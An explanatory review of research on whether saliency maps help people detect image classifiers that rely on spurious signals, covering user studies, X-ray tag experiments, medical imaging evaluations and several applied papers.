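In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% of them had experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of four breeds at a time, each with the model's prediction and a saliency map, and rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

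One model was normal, another had a random last layer, and a third was trained on shuffled labels. A fourth was trained on photographs in which each dog breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. In a fifth condition, the normal model classified breeds that were not in its training data.

The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The team chose among methods that had done better in randomization tests, so it left out guided backpropagation. The table shows the average ratings for two of the models.

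| Map shown | Normal model | Model that learned backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants firmly rejected the models with a random last layer or shuffled labels, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The model that had learned backgrounds was harder to judge, because its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs and participants could probably tell little from its predictions. Most noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. When the maps came from integrated gradients, participants rated this model slightly higher than the normal one.

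The type of map alone changed the normal model's average rating by about a point. But participants trusted the normal model no more with SmoothGrad, which removes much of the gradient's speckle, than with the gradient. This is weak evidence about whether people prefer sharper maps, because the study left out the sharpest ones and didn't ask participants to compare maps directly. It also had no group without maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the predictions in a task where they couldn't recognise a wrong answer themselves.

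Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and added a group without explanations. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. They told only some participants that the model might rely on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept defined by the user with example images, and a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

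| Explanation | No warning: normal model | No warning: faulty model | Warning: normal model | Warning: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV did so with one. SmoothGrad lowered the faulty model's median rating by one point, to 3, compared with showing participants no explanation. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company might well sell a model that its testers all rated 3.

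Other experiments they cite were not much more encouraging. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that LRP maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited help in predicting its output on new images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found saliency maps no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown spurious signals, and proposes a measure for comparing explanations of different types.

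### Guided backpropagation and the hospital tag

The 2022 study also tested guided backpropagation, but by computer. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one group, then trained networks to sort X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into the tagged group, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

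They then drew maps of tagged images and used SSIM to compare them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good for the faulty network but means a false alarm for the normal one.

| Images and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
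| Knees, faulty | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation was best at marking a tag that the network used, but also most likely to mark one that it did not use. SSIM's bias towards blank areas may partly explain both results, because the ideal map is blank except for the tag.

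Someone with both networks could still have learned something by comparing their guided maps, which scored 0.20 higher for the faulty network on hands, 0.13 higher on knees and 0.07 higher on dogs. For the gradient, the differences were 0.09, 0.09 and −0.05. With only one network, however, a guided map of a tagged X-ray would probably look like proof of a fault whether or not the network was faulty.

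An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On such hand X-rays, the guided maps of the two networks had a similarity of 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods, so they would give the inspector little reason to suspect a problem. The high similarity isn't necessarily wrong, since both networks may use the bones when there is no tag. Noise also lowers the similarity of the other methods' maps.

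All four methods did badly when the spurious signal was a blurred background instead of a tag. For the faulty networks, no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three image sets.

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues also ran a related test that resembles loading the wrong model by mistake. They drew maps of small pictures of clothing, once with a network trained to classify clothing and once with a network trained on handwritten digits. The guided maps from the two networks had a rank correlation of 0.51, the highest of 15 methods, while the correlation for the gradient maps was about zero. Someone who knew what the guided maps usually looked like could therefore miss the mix-up.

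### Medical images

Doctors often mark the diseased area in a scan, so researchers can measure how well a map matches it. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reviews several such evaluations. Arun and colleagues (2021) applied eight saliency methods to chest X-rays showing a collapsed lung or pneumonia, and concluded that using saliency maps in medical imaging needs more scrutiny. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM performed best, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. According to the review, papers on glaucoma, an eye disease, use these maps without evaluating them systematically.

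In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a three-dimensional ResNet without knowing which model had produced them. The maps highlighted a slice containing the lesion in 37 cases but never accurately marked the lesion's core.

These results show that the maps are poor at locating the lesion, but we can't tell from the radiologist's ratings whether the maps misrepresent the classifier or the classifier doesn't use the lesion. Testing this would require changing the lesion or the network and checking whether the class score and the map also change.

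Even a map that highlights the right area may not tell doctors what they need to know. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average satisfaction score of all the explanation techniques tested. One objected that the map shows where the system is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Another complained that it focused more on the most obvious anatomical boundaries than on the transitional areas, where surgery is most dangerous. A sharper map of the same boundaries would not have addressed either objection.

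Some medical papers make modest claims for their maps. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* describes a tuberculosis detector for chest X-rays. The team looked at a small selection of Grad-CAM and XRAI heatmaps to see whether they could serve as approximate guides to abnormalities. They called this step primarily exploratory because nobody had marked the abnormalities in the images.

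### Where early layers may be enough

In 2019, Böhle and colleagues used LRP with the z⁺ rule to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Sixt and colleagues suggest that a map that ignores the later layers may do little harm in this case. They argue that local, low-level features already predict the disease, and that the scans contain no conflicting evidence because the disease affects the whole brain.

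In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the later layers have to separate the evidence for each class. They have much less of this to do in a scan where nearly every abnormal patch of tissue supports the same diagnosis, so a map of what the early layers respond to may be close to a map of the evidence.

This defence is reasonable, but it assumes that the network relies on the tissue, which the map can't show. A mark left by the scanner is also local, low-level detail, and the map might highlight it whether or not the later layers use it. The defence would also fail for a network distinguishing Alzheimer's from another disease with similar tissue changes, because the maps for the two diagnoses could look the same. Finally, the defence requires the map to show texture. Sixt and colleagues observe that modified backpropagation tends to highlight contours instead, although Itazuri and colleagues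 did find fine texture in guided maps.

### Three applied papers that tested their maps

Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 kinds of diseased and healthy leaves with 99.4% accuracy. SmoothGrad seemed to find the disease well, as its highest-scoring pixel fell on damaged tissue in 62% of diseased leaves, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% expected by chance. Saini and Manikandan then randomised the network from the top down and computed the rank correlation between the new maps and the originals.

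| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the check, and they advise caution about its 62%. Diseased spots contrast strongly with the rest of the leaf, so a method that follows the image would find them too. The test for damaged tissue also favours such a method, because nobody had outlined the damage by hand and they instead marked leaf pixels whose colour fell outside the healthy range.

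Part of the 0.75 correlation may come from both maps highlighting the leaf, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of the map ignores the classifier. The leaves cover about 60% of the image, on a plain background. If two maps ranked every leaf pixel above every background pixel and otherwise had nothing in common, their rank correlation would be 3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.72. The real SmoothGrad maps separated leaf from background less cleanly, with only 70% of their weight on the leaf, so this can explain only part of the similarity. It may also be correct for the maps to keep highlighting the leaf if lower layers respond to it. The test shows that these maps reveal little about the classifier's last layers, but it used only 40 images, all of apple leaves.

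Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used Grad-CAM maps to check whether their classifier relied on the signing hand or the background. When they randomized the classifier's output layers and last convolutional stage, the maps became almost uniform instead of tracing the outlines in the photograph. They concluded that the maps reflect learned weights, not edges.

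The experiment shows that the maps depend on the last stage, as expected, because Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of that stage, which were now random. Ahmed and Syfullah show the result as pictures without a similarity score and did not randomize the earlier stages. They compared their maps with random ones in pixel-removal tests, but not with an edge filter. Grad-CAM beat the random maps, with a deletion area of 0.081 against 0.211, so its maps marked pixels that affect the prediction.

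The same tests included Grad-CAM++, whose maps were more compact and kept closely to the fingers. These maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM's. Their deletion area was 0.110, and their insertion area was 0.774, compared with 0.888 for Grad-CAM. Ahmed and Syfullah explain that the network uses evidence from the whole hand, some of which the sharper map leaves out.

The third paper, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), studied a detector of AI-generated pictures in product reviews. It compared seventeen maps with a random one on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. Two of the seventeen, an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image, did not use the detector.

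The edge filter's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the edited area in 65% of the photographs, the highest rate among methods that gave a usable map for every photograph. Occlusion, which hides one patch at a time and records how the output changes, reached 60.5%. Kuturin and colleagues also ran a removal test, blurring the highlighted regions and measuring the effect on the detector. Occlusion and eleven other methods beat the random map in this test, but the edge filter did not do so reliably, despite its higher location score.

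That ranking depends on the detector and the test. On an earlier version of the detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map did better than a random one. Replacing regions with an average colour instead of a blur also reversed the result on that version for the maps built from image regions. Kuturin and colleagues did not repeat this comparison on the final detector, and they acknowledge that beating a map that ignores the detector doesn't show that a map is faithful.

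They also measured the effect of software tidying up a map for display. With the same detector, hiding the low scores in their chosen map raised the share of its weight inside the edited area from 28% to 48%. But it lowered the map's average precision, which measures how well the scores separate edited pixels from the rest, from 0.486 to 0.434.

### When a sharp map is enough

A saliency map can help outline an object without being faithful to the network. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* mentions work by Dubost and colleagues, who used saliency maps to help segment structures in brain scans without detailed annotations. A person can compare the resulting outline with the scan. An edge filter that improves the outline is welcome, because nobody is using the map to draw conclusions about the network. But sharper maps don't always give better outlines. In Mahendran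 and Vedaldi's segmentation test, guided maps did no better than the gradient.

Pointing a person to part of an image is similar, provided the person then judges the image independently. A radiologist can use a heatmap to decide where to look first. But if the radiologist uses it to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, the map has to show what the classifier responded to. Kuturin and colleagues face the same choice, since a marketplace that rejects a photograph may have to justify its decision on appeal. They offer their map as "a localiser, not an explanation".

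A saliency map used for debugging must be faithful to the part of the model that might be at fault. When the sign-language classifier confused two signs, the Grad-CAM maps for the right and the wrong sign both fell on the same hand. This suggests that the background wasn't to blame, but it doesn't explain the mistake. The classifier had also partly learned to recognise familiar signers, so its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 85.2% on people it had not seen in training. A highlighted hand couldn't reveal this problem, because the signers' hands are in the same place as the signs.

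Some faults have no specific location in a picture. An early version of the AI-image detector scored 0.9999 out of 1 on new products because the real and generated pictures came in different file formats. Traces of compression cover the whole picture, so even a sharp outline could not have singled them out. Kuturin and colleagues exposed the fault by saving the generated pictures in the same format as the real ones, and the score fell to 0.7254.
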